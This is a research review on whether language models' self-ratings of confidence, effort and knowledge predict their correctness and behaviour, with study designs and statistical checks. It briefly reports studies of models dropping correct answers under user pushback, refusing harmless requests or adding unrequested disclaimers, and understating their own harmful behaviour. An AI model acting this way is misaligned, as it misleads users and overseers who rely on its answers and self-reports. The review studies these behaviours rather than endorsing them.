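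Effort ratings could also help because they bunch less at the favourable end of the scale. Across the twelve models, 37.3% of confidence ratings were 10 out of 10, while only 6.0% of effort ratings were 1, the most favourable rating. For example, a model might answer six questions and get only the first three right. It might give effort ratings of 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8, and confidence ratings of 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 and 7. Both sets are consistent with the same ordering of the answers, but effort has an AUROC of 1 and confidence only 0.67, because five of the confidence ratings are tied at 10.

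The seven small models that failed Cacioli's screen are an extreme case. Only 3% to 13% of their confidence ratings were below the ceiling, and any information the ratings gave about correctness came from those few. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' results also offer some support for this explanation. Confidence, ability and the affective ratings predicted failure better on tasks where their values were more spread out, while effort predicted it about equally well regardless of spread.

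They also tried better ways of asking for confidence on five of the easier tasks, such as having the model list its four best guesses with a confidence for each. For GPT-5.2 mini, this raised the AUROC of confidence to 0.89, the same as for its ability rating. For the two open models, effort still predicted success much better than confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.89 for Qwen and 0.83 for Llama. So asking for confidence in a better way may be enough for some models, but others may need the second rating.

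Confidence may also have performed worse partly because it always came last in the main experiment. Asking for confidence alone gave similar ratings, but the researchers didn't report whether those ratings predicted failure equally well. When models rated themselves before answering and gave confidence first, confidence ranked questions better than effort did for most models. But that experiment also changed the timing, so it can't show that order was responsible. Randomizing the order of all the ratings, including confidence, would settle whether order matters.

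### Asking for confidence twice

A second confidence question can test whether an effort rating adds distinct information. If effort helps only because it is another noisy measure of the same judgement, asking for confidence again in different words should help about as much. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a study of people in which averaging two confidence ratings from the same person improved accuracy.

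How much a second reading can add depends on reliability. By the Spearman–Brown formula, using two readings with a reliability of r instead of one multiplies the explained share by

2 / (1 + r).

If we treat pseudo-R² as such a share, which is only approximately right, a value of 0.13 would rise to 0.14 at a reliability of 0.86, 0.16 at 0.60 and 0.19 at 0.40. Noise alone could therefore explain the whole gain from effort in the worked example only if the reliability of confidence were as low as about 0.40.

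*Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet to rate their confidence on 100 questions using two wordings. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88, which is some evidence that confidence ratings are reliable. Other measurements may be much noisier. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives 0.70 to 0.90 as the usual reliability range for established human questionnaires and reports that many measurements of language models fall well below it. Two sets of ratings can also agree closely without being informative if they share a problem, such as the model's habit of writing 10.

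For this reason the control needs two extra confidence questions. One keeps the 1-to-10 scale and changes the words. The other changes the scale as well, for example by asking for the chance that the answer is wrong, from 0 to 100. The experimenter asks each question in its own copy of the finished conversation. Starting from a pseudo-R² of 0.13 with the original confidence rating, and supposing that effort raises it to 0.19, the three explanations predict different results:

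| Rating added to the original confidence | If effort is a second noisy reading | If effort only uses its scale better | If effort measures something extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in new words, same scale | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Chance of being wrong, 0 to 100 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Effort | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The middle column assumes that the new scale spreads the ratings out, which the experimenter can check by counting how many fall at one end of the scale. Results may fall between the columns, since more than one explanation can be true. A stricter test predicts success from two confidence ratings, then checks whether adding an effort rating improves the prediction more than adding a third confidence rating would.

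Bhattacharyya and colleagues nearly ran this control when they compared verbal and numeric ratings. But the models solved each task again, so the two ratings could refer to different answers. The researchers also didn't test whether using both ratings would match the gain from effort.

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested how much confidence ratings for the same answers change when the question is reworded. They took 99 trivia answers each from DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They then asked again with different wording, and a third time asked how likely the answer was to be wrong. The ratings moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. With a threshold of 0.8, the new wording changed the decision on 4% to 9% of answers.

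Claude's AUROC fell from 0.959 to 0.927 with the paraphrase and to 0.909 with the reversed question, while DeepSeek's rose from 0.920 to 0.944 with the paraphrase. These differences are almost as large as some of the gains reported for effort, but they are very uncertain. DeepSeek made only nine errors, so moving one error from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change its AUROC by 0.11. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues also didn't test whether two wordings combined predicted better than one.

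A proper test needs many more wrong answers. With 500 right and 500 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.015. Because all the ratings cover the same answers, differences between their AUROCs are usually more precise than they would be if each rating covered a separate set. A gap of 0.03 or 0.04 between the effort rating and a second confidence question should be detectable.

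## Testing whether self-ratings predict what a model does

An agent's self-rating can predict what it does without predicting whether it succeeds, or the reverse. If an agent rates its knowledge of some payment code at 0.9, the rating might predict that its fix will pass the tests, or that it will start editing without opening another file or asking the user anything. If the agent is often wrong about what it knows but acts on its mistaken view, its ratings will predict its actions better than its success. Testing ratings against behaviour therefore needs its own criterion, meaning the outcome that the rating is supposed to predict.

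### Choosing a behaviour and checking its reliability

A useful criterion is something that an observer can record and that varies from case to case. The rating's name should also imply a prediction about it. For example, if a "know" rating measures what its name suggests, an agent with a low rating should search more or ask more questions than one with a high rating.

*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build such a measure. It defines 23 habits of agents, each with fixed labels and a rule for choosing between them. One habit is whether an agent asks the user questions only before its first answer, only after it, both or never. Eighteen models each did 86 everyday tasks three times. To choose a model to label the records, the researchers had three people label 17 of them and compared four models' labels with the majority label. The best model matched the majority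 in 84% of 364 cases.

Noise in a behaviour score limits how strongly even a perfect self-rating can correlate with that score. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, estimated this limit for each model on nine tests of behaviour, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. They left out model-test pairs where the behaviour was too noisy or too constant to predict.

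They also estimated how much of the predictable behaviour was particular to each model:

model-specific share = 1 − (correlation with other models' average behaviour / highest possible correlation)².

If a model's success rates across school subjects correlate at 0.83 with other models' average rates, and the highest possible correlation is 0.85, only about 0.05 of the predictable variation is specific to that model. The model could predict its own results well by knowing only which subjects are hard for models in general. The estimated shares of model-specific variation ran from about 0.04 for tests of capability to about 0.97 for tests of whether agents follow policies, so a failure of self-knowledge is much more informative on the policy tests.

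A reliable measure of behaviour can still be the wrong criterion if it comes from a different setting than the one being predicted. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) measured models' behaviour on 20 qualities in several settings. Within a setting, profiles from two halves of the test material correlated at 0.93. But a model's profile when making decisions for itself correlated at only 0.63 with its profile when carrying out tasks. An analyst who wants to predict how an agent carries out tasks should therefore measure its behaviour during tasks.

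### A questionnaire written for language models

Earlier questionnaires may have failed to predict models' behaviour because they describe human personality. To test this explanation, Contreras wrote 300 questions about things that assistants do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers that nobody asked for. For 240 of the questions, a model rates from 1 to 5 how well a statement describes its typical behaviour. The other 60 describe a situation and offer four possible responses. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every question 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

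Factor analysis of the 240 statements produced five scales with 100 statements in total. Parallel analysis had suggested 19 factors, but Contreras compared solutions with five to nine factors and judged that five was the clearest and most repeatable. The same factors appeared in both halves of the runs, with congruence of at least 0.957.

For the behaviour samples, each model answered 20 ordinary requests five times, which gave 2,500 replies. One request, for example, asked for restaurant recommendations in a way that invited strong opinions. 151 people rated 300 of the replies, and three model judges rated all the replies except those from models made by their own developer. People and judges used the same five statements, one per scale. The statement for guardedness was that the AI had held back from fully engaging with the request.

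| Scale | Alpha | Reliability of people's ratings | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | 0.97 | 0.31 | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | 0.94 | 0.62 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

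Models' self-reports correlated with people's ratings at 0.09 on average, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the ratings doesn't explain the weak correlation, since correcting for noise left the correlations for every scale except verbosity between −0.18 and 0.26. Guardedness had the most reliable ratings and the closest agreement between people and judges, yet models that described themselves as guarded did not seem guarded to others. For example, Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it nearly two standard deviations above average.

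Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is fairly large, given that the reliability of the ratings limited it to about 0.56. But with 25 models, the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Contreras found somewhat stronger evidence of a real link by analysing each of the 20 requests separately: the correlation averaged 0.22 and was positive for 13 of them. Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted the number of words in a reply (0.12), so any link is with unrequested material rather than length.

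### Why internal consistency did not protect the instrument

A habit of agreeing with statements can produce a high alpha by itself, and the published scoring key suggests that this happened here. Contreras worded about half of the original statements in reverse, but on four of the five scales, all the statements kept after selection are scored in the same direction. A model scores as more responsive by rejecting all 29 responsiveness statements, including both that it treats instructions as a starting point and that it follows them exactly even when it knows a better way. Rejecting both makes little sense as a description of behaviour, but a general reluctance to agree would produce that pattern.

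The deference scale has a similar problem. A model scores high by disagreeing with 26 statements, most of them flattering, such as that it matches the length of its answers to the complexity of the question. Every model averaged below 2 out of 5. Contreras interprets this as the models rejecting a deferential description of themselves, but they could equally all have been agreeing with flattering statements. Contreras acknowledges that habitual agreement may have inflated alpha, and warns that boldness and verbosity kept few reversed statements.

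These problems weaken the conclusion that the gap comes from self-report itself. If the responsiveness scale mostly measures reluctance to agree, we have little reason to expect it to predict responsive behaviour, however well models can describe themselves. Verbosity may have done best because its statements are closer to what people rated. The statements include giving more background than the user requested, and people rated whether each reply gave more information than the user had asked for.

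The models' rankings on statement questions were unrelated to their rankings on situation questions about the same topics, with an average correlation of −0.07. This mismatch should also have raised doubts before anyone looked at behaviour. Alpha can't detect it because alpha compares only questions in the same format.

It also missed a scoring mistake. An earlier version of the analysis failed to reverse some answers when calculating the scores, although the alphas came from correctly reversed answers. The faulty guardedness scores correlated at −0.42 with the corrected ones. The earlier version had reported a positive correlation between self-reported and observed guardedness, which disappeared when the mistake was fixed.

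### The risk of using model judges as the criterion

Self-reported responsiveness predicted behaviour quite well, at 0.53, when Contreras's model judges rated the replies, but the figure was 0.18 with people's ratings. Model judges are cheaper than people and could rate every reply, but a researcher who used only model judges would have missed this difference.

The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is only modest evidence of a bias shared by judges and self-reports. Its p-value is 0.04 before correcting for the five scales, and Contreras could not rule out that one common quality explains all three measures. Length and formatting don't explain the agreement between self-reports and judges, since controlling for them raised the correlation to 0.67. Contreras suggests that both may reflect a standard, learned in training, for how a helpful assistant sounds. Alternatively, more capable models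 may be less inclined to agree with everything and may also write replies that judges prefer.

The judges' bias is clearer for verbosity. Their ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings, so the judges were close to counting words. Having people rate a sample of the same behaviour, as both Contreras and Song and colleagues did, can reveal a bias that all the judges share, whereas adding more judges would not.

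### Human questionnaires against everyday tasks

Jung and colleagues compared questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality with tasks people might really give a model. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for male and female candidates, and the researchers counted stereotyped words. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race, and the researchers checked whether white users got more prosperous ones. For morality, the models advised on real dilemmas.

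Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another as theory predicts. Sexism and racism scores correlated at 0.47, support for authority correlated at 0.43 with benevolent sexism (the view that women are pure and need protection), and concern for fairness correlated at −0.37 with hostile sexism. But the scores' correlations with behaviour were weakly positive at best, and negative for sexism and racism. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but used many words about warmth in its letters for women. Only 16 models did these tasks, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.5 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance. The results are therefore stronger evidence that a low score is no reassurance than that it predicts worse behaviour.

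Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or race trigger safety training that a request for a letter does not. If so, that training could also explain why the questionnaires agree, since a model that has learned to reject offensive statements will reject them on every questionnaire.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) similarly compared two profiles of values and personality for eight open models, one from standard questionnaires and one from the probabilities each model assigned to different replies to everyday questions. Each reply expressed a particular value. On the questionnaires, each model answered questions about the same value consistently, and giving it a demographic persona shifted its answers much as people's answers vary with their demographics. The reply probabilities showed neither pattern.

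Inconsistent replies are a problem for both the questionnaire and the behaviour score. If a model favours tradition in its reply to one everyday question but not in another, it may have no general tendency to favour tradition for a questionnaire to predict. The behaviour score would then also be a poor criterion, because an average of unrelated replies is unreliable.

### Asking about a specific act

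*The Personality Illusion* found that models' self-reported personality traits did not reliably predict their behaviour. Broad traits predict single acts poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Several of the same researchers then asked in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* whether the questionnaire was the problem. They replaced it with questions from the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's intentions to do a specific thing in a specific situation predict whether they do it. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

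Eleven models did four tasks. They turned over cards in a gambling game, faced pressure to agree with a wrong answer, reported their confidence in two stages as a test of honesty, and sorted words in a test of implicit bias. Before each task, they answered questions about it, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully. The questions came in two versions, each about a different policy, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. Combining these versions with different temperatures, random seeds and system prompts gave 54 runs per model and task. The prompts did not instruct the models to act as they had said they would.

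These are the average correlations within models, using intentions for cards and group pressure and attitudes for honesty:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Best Big Five trait, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Group pressure | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.06 to 0.07 |

In the same conversation, the correlation averaged 0.40 across these three tasks, which is within the usual range for people. Including the implicit bias task lowers the average to 0.25, because its correlation was −0.59. Models that reported a stronger intention to sort without bias gave more stereotyped answers. The researchers count this as support for their theory, since people who try to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it, but an operator who relied on the models' self-ratings would still have been misled.

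The comparison with people is also indirect, because human studies compare people with one another, while these correlations are within one model. The researchers scored behaviour by how well it fitted the policy named in the questions. Suppose a model always plays cautiously, and rates its intention at 6 for the cautious policy and 2 for the bold one. Its 54 runs would then give a correlation of 1, although they contain only one real comparison, between the two policies. The model has described itself correctly, but the result doesn't show whether its ratings follow smaller changes in its behaviour.

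When models rated themselves and did the tasks in separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation overall between self-ratings and behaviour, and Qwen 235B's fell from 0.72 to −0.14. The models' self-ratings stayed fairly similar whether the conversations were shared or separate, but their behaviour on the group pressure task changed, with a correlation of −0.02 between the two arrangements. Answering questions about a policy seems to have pushed models towards following it, and so to have partly created the behaviour that the questionnaire appeared to predict.

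Self-reports predicted behaviour best for honesty, though the researchers call this result provisional because the two honesty policies weren't exact opposites and they could not apply one of their checks. They also gave each model a range of personas. This made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but it did not restore the link with behaviour for any model that had lost it.

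Empirica's ratings stay in the agent's conversation, so the same thing could happen there. An agent that has just written 0.40 for "know" may search more because it wrote 0.40. That might be useful in practice, but it would not show that the rating measured anything that existed before the agent wrote it. An experimenter could test this by collecting the rating in a copy of the conversation and letting the agent continue in the original, where it can't see the rating.

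### Confidence and the decision to stand by an answer

A model's confidence in an answer is specific and refers to something the model has just done, so it has a better chance of predicting behaviour. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested it against two outcomes on the same questions. The model answered a question and then, in a separate step, rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose either to show it to an imaginary user (commit) or to reply "I don't know" (abstain). The first stage did not mention this choice. The study used eight models, four of them reasoning models, and questions from four benchmarks.

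Kumaran compared the two outcomes with the decision-truth gap:

decision-truth gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness.

The AUROC for the decision is the chance that an answer the model commits to has a higher confidence rating than one it withholds. Across 46 combinations of model, benchmark, prompt and rating format, the gap between this AUROC and the AUROC for correctness averaged 0.16. Kumaran also calculated confidence from the probabilities that the model gave to the answer options. In the four non-reasoning models, the average gap for this token-probability confidence was only 0.015, so it predicted the decision and correctness about equally well.

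A gap of 0.16 could arise even if stated confidence contained only accurate information about correctness. Suppose a model rates 100 answers, accurately giving 50 of them a 90% chance of being right and the other 50 a 50% chance, and withholds the second group. Confidence then predicts the decision to withhold with an AUROC of 1. It predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.74, because 25 of the withheld answers are right and five of the others are wrong. The gap is 0.26.

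Kumaran recognises this rival explanation, in which the model estimates its chance of being right and abstains below a threshold. The test against it uses residuals:

residual confidence = stated confidence − the confidence predicted from token probabilities.

In the non-reasoning models, token probabilities predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, so subtracting the part of stated confidence that they predict should remove most of its information about correctness. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness only at chance level (median 0.49). When the subtraction was reversed, the remainder of token-probability confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.69 and the decision with 0.63.

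Kumaran argues that if the threshold account were true, the residual would be noise and would predict neither whether the model withholds an answer nor whether the answer is correct. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a separate readiness to commit. But in the threshold account as Kumaran describes it, the model applies the threshold to its noisy confidence, so the noise would affect which answers it withholds. The residual would then predict withholding but not correctness, which is the pattern Kumaran found.

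That noise probably doesn't come from random variation in a single reply, because the rating and the decision came from separate steps. A stable mistake about correctness would fit better. For example, a model reviewing its answer might mistake familiarity with the topic for knowledge of the answer. It would then rate the answer highly and commit to it, whether or not it was right. The results don't distinguish a readiness to commit from an estimate of correctness that is often wrong in the same way.

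Evidence from inside the models leaves the same question open. Kumaran trained simple classifiers on Gemma 4 31B's internal activity just after it answered, before it saw the option to abstain. The classifiers predicted whether it would abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, and whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. Kumaran also used this activity to find a direction linked to stated confidence but not to token probabilities. Shifting the model's activity in that direction later, as it chose whether to abstain, changed how often it did. This is good evidence that the rating and the decision share a cause in that model, but that cause could still be a faulty estimate of correctness.

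A high confidence rating is better evidence that a model will keep its answer than that the answer is right. If an agent already decides when to stop, a confidence threshold will partly duplicate that decision and so add less protection than it seems to.

### Whether the answer is about this model

A self-report can predict behaviour without any self-knowledge if it describes what AI assistants usually do. Blandfort and Pawar tested for this by asking twelve models the same questions about themselves and about "capable AI agents in general". When models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at 0.04. When they saw the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24. But predictions about AI agents in general did about as well, at 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves did better, at 0.35.

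Access to their own records didn't give the models an advantage either. A model given a record of its behaviour on part of a test scored 0.19 at predicting the rest, while a different model given the same record scored 0.28. Leading models were no better than smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour. The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was that models reported less harmful behaviour than they attributed to a generic agent.

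The form of the question mattered more. On the pushback test, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would abandon a correct answer 0% of the time in every subject, so its predictions could not distinguish between subjects. When asked to compare situations, a model that denies ever doing something can still indicate where it is more likely to do it. Asking models which of two situations would produce more of a behaviour raised the average correlation from 0.04 to 0.22, even without the test questions.

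Song and colleagues' agents correctly described their most common behaviour on about half of the 23 habits. This result needs the same control, since someone who named the most common behaviour among all agents might do as well.

### Which questions have predicted which behaviour

| What the model rated or predicted | Behaviour | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Its attitudes, on human questionnaires | Letters, housing advice and moral advice | Weak or negative |
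| Its general habits as an assistant | People's ratings of its replies | 0.09 on average, 0.40 for verbosity |
| Its intentions or attitudes on a named task, same conversation | Behaviour in that task | 0.22 to 0.67, but −0.59 for implicit bias |
| The same, in separate conversations | Behaviour in that task | 0.53 for honesty, near zero for group pressure |
| How often it would do something, given the exact test questions | Measured rates on nine tests | 0.24, no better than questions about AI agents in general |
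| Its confidence in an answer it has given | Whether it stands by the answer | AUROC 0.16 higher than for correctness |

Specific questions have predicted behaviour better than general ones, most clearly when they concerned an act the model had just discussed or an answer it had just given. That is mildly encouraging for ratings such as "know" and "uncertainty", which refer to the task at hand, but none of these studies tested whether such ratings predict what a coding agent does next. An operator could collect the ratings in a separate copy of the conversation and check whether low "know" ratings predict more searching or more questions to the user. The operator would also need a second model to rate how much a typical agent would know about the same task. If the second model's ratings predict the agent's behaviour equally well, the agent's own rating probably describes the task.

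## Testing whether a rating responds to the state it names

Ratings that change together in ordinary work may still have separate causes. An experimenter can test this by varying one thing at a time and checking which of an agent's "know", "uncertainty" and "context" ratings change.

### Three changes and three ratings

Suppose the job is to change how long users of a web application stay logged in. The experimenter prepares versions that differ in three ways:

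- The application uses either a popular web framework or an obscure one.
- The request is either clear ("log users out after 30 idle minutes") or ambiguous ("make login stricter").
- The agent gets either the settings file it needs or an unrelated file of the same length.

Combining these gives eight versions of the job. A fresh copy of the agent rates each version before starting work, since differences in the finished work could also change the ratings. The effect of a change on a rating is

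effect = average rating in the four versions with the change − average rating in the four without it.

The wording of the questions determines what counts as a pass. Empirica's uncertainty rating covers doubt of any kind, so it could correctly rise after all three changes. For this test, the experimenter would ask a narrower question, such as how unsure the agent is about what the user wants. The "know" rating would refer to the framework, and the "context" rating to the files.

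These are invented results for a scale that passes, with ratings from 0 to 1:

| Change | know | uncertainty | context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure framework | −0.35 | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| Ambiguous request | −0.03 | +0.30 | −0.04 |
| Settings file withheld | −0.05 | +0.06 | −0.40 |

And these are for a scale that fails:

| Change | know | uncertainty | context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure framework | −0.30 | +0.29 | −0.27 |
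| Ambiguous request | −0.10 | +0.11 | −0.09 |
| Settings file withheld | −0.21 | +0.20 | −0.19 |

On the passing scale, the matching rating moves by 0.35 on average and the other two by 0.04. On the failing scale, the averages are 0.20 and 0.19. The failing scale responds to the job, but its three ratings move in the same proportions whatever the change, as they would if they all reflected one judgement of difficulty. A scale can pass even if some non-matching ratings also move. If the uncertainty rating rose after every change while the know and context ratings each responded to only one, the three would still carry different information.

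If the effect of a change varies between jobs with a standard deviation of 0.20, the average effect over 64 jobs has a standard error of 0.025. A rating that stays within a small part of its range will show small effects, so the analyst should also divide each effect by that rating's usual variation between runs.

Each change needs a check that doesn't rely on ratings. The agent should do worse on a quiz about the obscure framework, people should disagree about what the ambiguous request means, and the agent should succeed less often without the settings file. The prompt shouldn't announce the change, because an agent that reads "the settings file is missing" can lower its context rating based on that statement alone.

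### What experimenters have changed so far

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), researchers trained a model with 52 billion parameters to estimate the probability that it knew the answer to a question. For one obscure question, the estimate rose from 18% to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although they had not trained the model to allow for documents. Relevant articles also raised the average estimate across a set of trivia questions, and short articles raised it more than long ones.

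This shows that an estimate of knowledge can respond to a document, which makes it harder to separate "know" from "context". In the design above, the settings file should raise the "context" rating and leave "know" about the same. But the 2022 estimate covered both what the model remembered and what it could read in the prompt. An agent that understood "know" that way would fail the test even though its ratings were sensible.

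For ambiguity, Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, offer a useful definition. They compare a model's probabilities for the next word with those of an ideal model that lacks no relevant knowledge:

total uncertainty = spread of the ideal model's probabilities + gap between the ideal model and the real one.

Any spread that remains in the ideal model comes from the question or from the many ways of wording an answer. The gap between the real model and the ideal one is the real model's ignorance. A rating of ambiguity should rise with the spread, and a rating of knowledge should fall as the gap grows. Counting how often a model's answers differ between runs can't separate ignorance from ambiguity, because both make answers vary. Bakman and colleagues' method estimates only the gap. It also assumes that the model already has a relevant document, so it doesn't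 test whether a model can detect that the document it needs is missing.

Neither study collected knowledge, uncertainty and context ratings together while changing familiarity, clarity and access separately, so they can't show whether a scale like Empirica's would pass this test.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of failure in a different kind of self-report. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence and then reported whether their temperature was high or low. The researchers varied the actual temperature from 0 to 2 and, separately, whether the prompt asked for a factual sentence, a crazy one or just a sentence. Whatever the actual temperature, the models nearly always reported a high one after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence.

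Temperature is hard for a model to rate, though, because the software applies it after the network has computed its word probabilities. The model can infer it only from the text already written. A model may have better information about what it knows than about its temperature.

### The outside-rater test

A rating can respond to the right change without containing any information specific to the agent, since any reader can see that a framework is obscure. To check for this, an experimenter shows another model the same task and answer, asks it to predict whether the answer is right, and compares the AUROC of its predictions with that of the agent's rating. If the other model does as well, the agent's rating may still be worth collecting because it takes less compute than running a second model.

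An outside model can also predict a model's correctness better than the model itself does because it knows the subject better. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether answers to MMLU questions were right. Qwen predicted the correctness of Llama's answers better than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more of the answers. It got 83.5% of the questions right, compared with Llama's 78.3%. Having each model predict the correctness of both models' answers helps to separate general predictive ability from self-knowledge. A generally better predictor will be more accurate on both sets of answers, while self-knowledge should give each model an advantage on its own.

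Xiao and colleagues also hid the answers, so each model had to predict success from the question alone. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. But always predicting that Llama would be right would also have been about 78% accurate, so this comparison was unlikely to reveal self-knowledge even if it existed.

Another test used a much smaller Qwen model trained on the past results of eight models. It separated Llama's right answers from its wrong ones better than Llama's own confidence did, with an AUROC 0.265 higher. This is a poor test of self-knowledge because Llama's confidence had no such training, but it is a good argument for keeping records of past results.

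### Evidence on privileged self-knowledge

Privileged self-knowledge is information about itself that a model can use but an outsider with the same evidence can't. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the results as mixed. They disagree partly because researchers compared models with different outsiders.

The best-known positive result comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They trained models on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour and then asked hypothetical questions, such as what the second character of the model's answer to a given prompt would be. Another model, trained on the same examples, served as the outsider. These are the accuracies on sets of prompts that the training had not included:

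| Model whose behaviour was the target | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More training data did not close the gap. The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, with no questions about GPT-4o itself. Afterwards it predicted its new behaviour with 35.4% accuracy and its old behaviour with 21.7%.

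The advantage held only under narrow conditions. Before the special training, models predicted themselves about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. They also failed to predict features of long outputs, such as the length of a reply. Llama scored 74.5% at predicting whether hints or challenges would sway its own answers, while GPT-4o scored 76.5% at predicting the same thing about Llama. The conditions in which self-prediction worked are very different from those of an ordinary agent rating its readiness for an hour of coding.

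Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise a different objection. A model might predict itself well because it resembles itself more than any other model does, just as it would predict a closely related model well. They tested 21 open models, some differing only in the random numbers used to start their training. They compared the probabilities a model gave to a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one with its answers when asked which was acceptable.

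If a model has privileged access to its own internal states, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a near-identical model's. A study that controlled for similarity between models found no such advantage, either for grammar or in a simpler test of choosing the next word. A model's answers about grammar correlated with its own sentence probabilities at no more than 0.25.

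Both results can be right if Llama predicts itself better than GPT-4o can, but no better than a near copy of Llama could. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly suggests that a model can draw on abstractions it has learned without observing its own processing. An operator can make the stricter comparison by giving the task and answer to a fresh copy of the agent's own model.

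Newer studies also disagree. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of its answer helps other models predict its behaviour. The model's own explanations helped more than those from a model of another family that had given the same answer. This held in every family, including Gemma 3, where access to a separate reasoning trace can't be the reason because the models don't produce one. But all the comparison explanations came from other families, so explanations from a more similar model might have helped just as much.

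*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect each model's answers. The two models predicted Qwen's behaviour equally well, and the same was true for Llama's. This is evidence against privileged access, though only in two small models.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that ordinary test sets may hide a model's self-knowledge because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Whatever predicts one model's success therefore tends to predict another's. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On full test sets, a model's own activity generally predicted its success no better than another model's activity. On factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong,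 a model's own activity had an advantage of about 5%, but in mathematics it had none.

Choosing those questions probably exaggerates the advantage, because if the outsider's activity reflects whether it knows the answer, that signal points the wrong way on every one of them. But the signal could only lower the probe's accuracy if it contained something specific to the outsider, so the result is still fair evidence that models carry private information about which facts they know. It doesn't show that models use this information in their spoken ratings.

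### Length, difficulty and model size

Bhattacharyya and colleagues checked whether simpler features of the task could explain why self-ratings predict success. They first predicted success from the lengths of the prompt and the reply, then measured how much each rating improved the prediction. They repeated this with two difficulty ratings from Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the twelve models in the study. Opus saw each question but not the answer, and rated how hard the question would be for a typical language model and for a typical graduate. The table gives the average gain in pseudo-R² from adding each rating:

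| Rating added | After length, standard tasks | After length, hard tasks | After difficulty, standard tasks | After difficulty, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.088 | 0.083 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| Ability | 0.061 | 0.072 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| Confidence | 0.058 | 0.067 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

An outside rater's difficulty ratings explain most of why effort ratings predict success, while length can't explain it. After controlling for difficulty, effort ratings add less than a tenth of the predictive power they add after controlling for length, and confidence ratings add slightly more than effort ratings.

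Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that the competence ratings largely keep their predictive value. Many of the gains are still statistically significant, although on hard tasks effort's gain is significant for only six of the twelve models. But with thousands of questions per model, even a small gain can be statistically significant, and noise in Opus's ratings could produce some of the gain, as in Westfall and Yarkoni's ice cream example. Most likely, the effort ratings mainly reflect how hard a question looks to any capable model.

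The twelve models also largely agreed on which tasks took the most effort. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement between rankings) to 1 (complete agreement), was 0.83 for effort on standard tasks and 0.57 for confidence. This pattern would arise if the same tasks were difficult for all the models. The researchers think it arises because effort ratings differ more between tasks and so give more repeatable rankings, though both explanations could be true.

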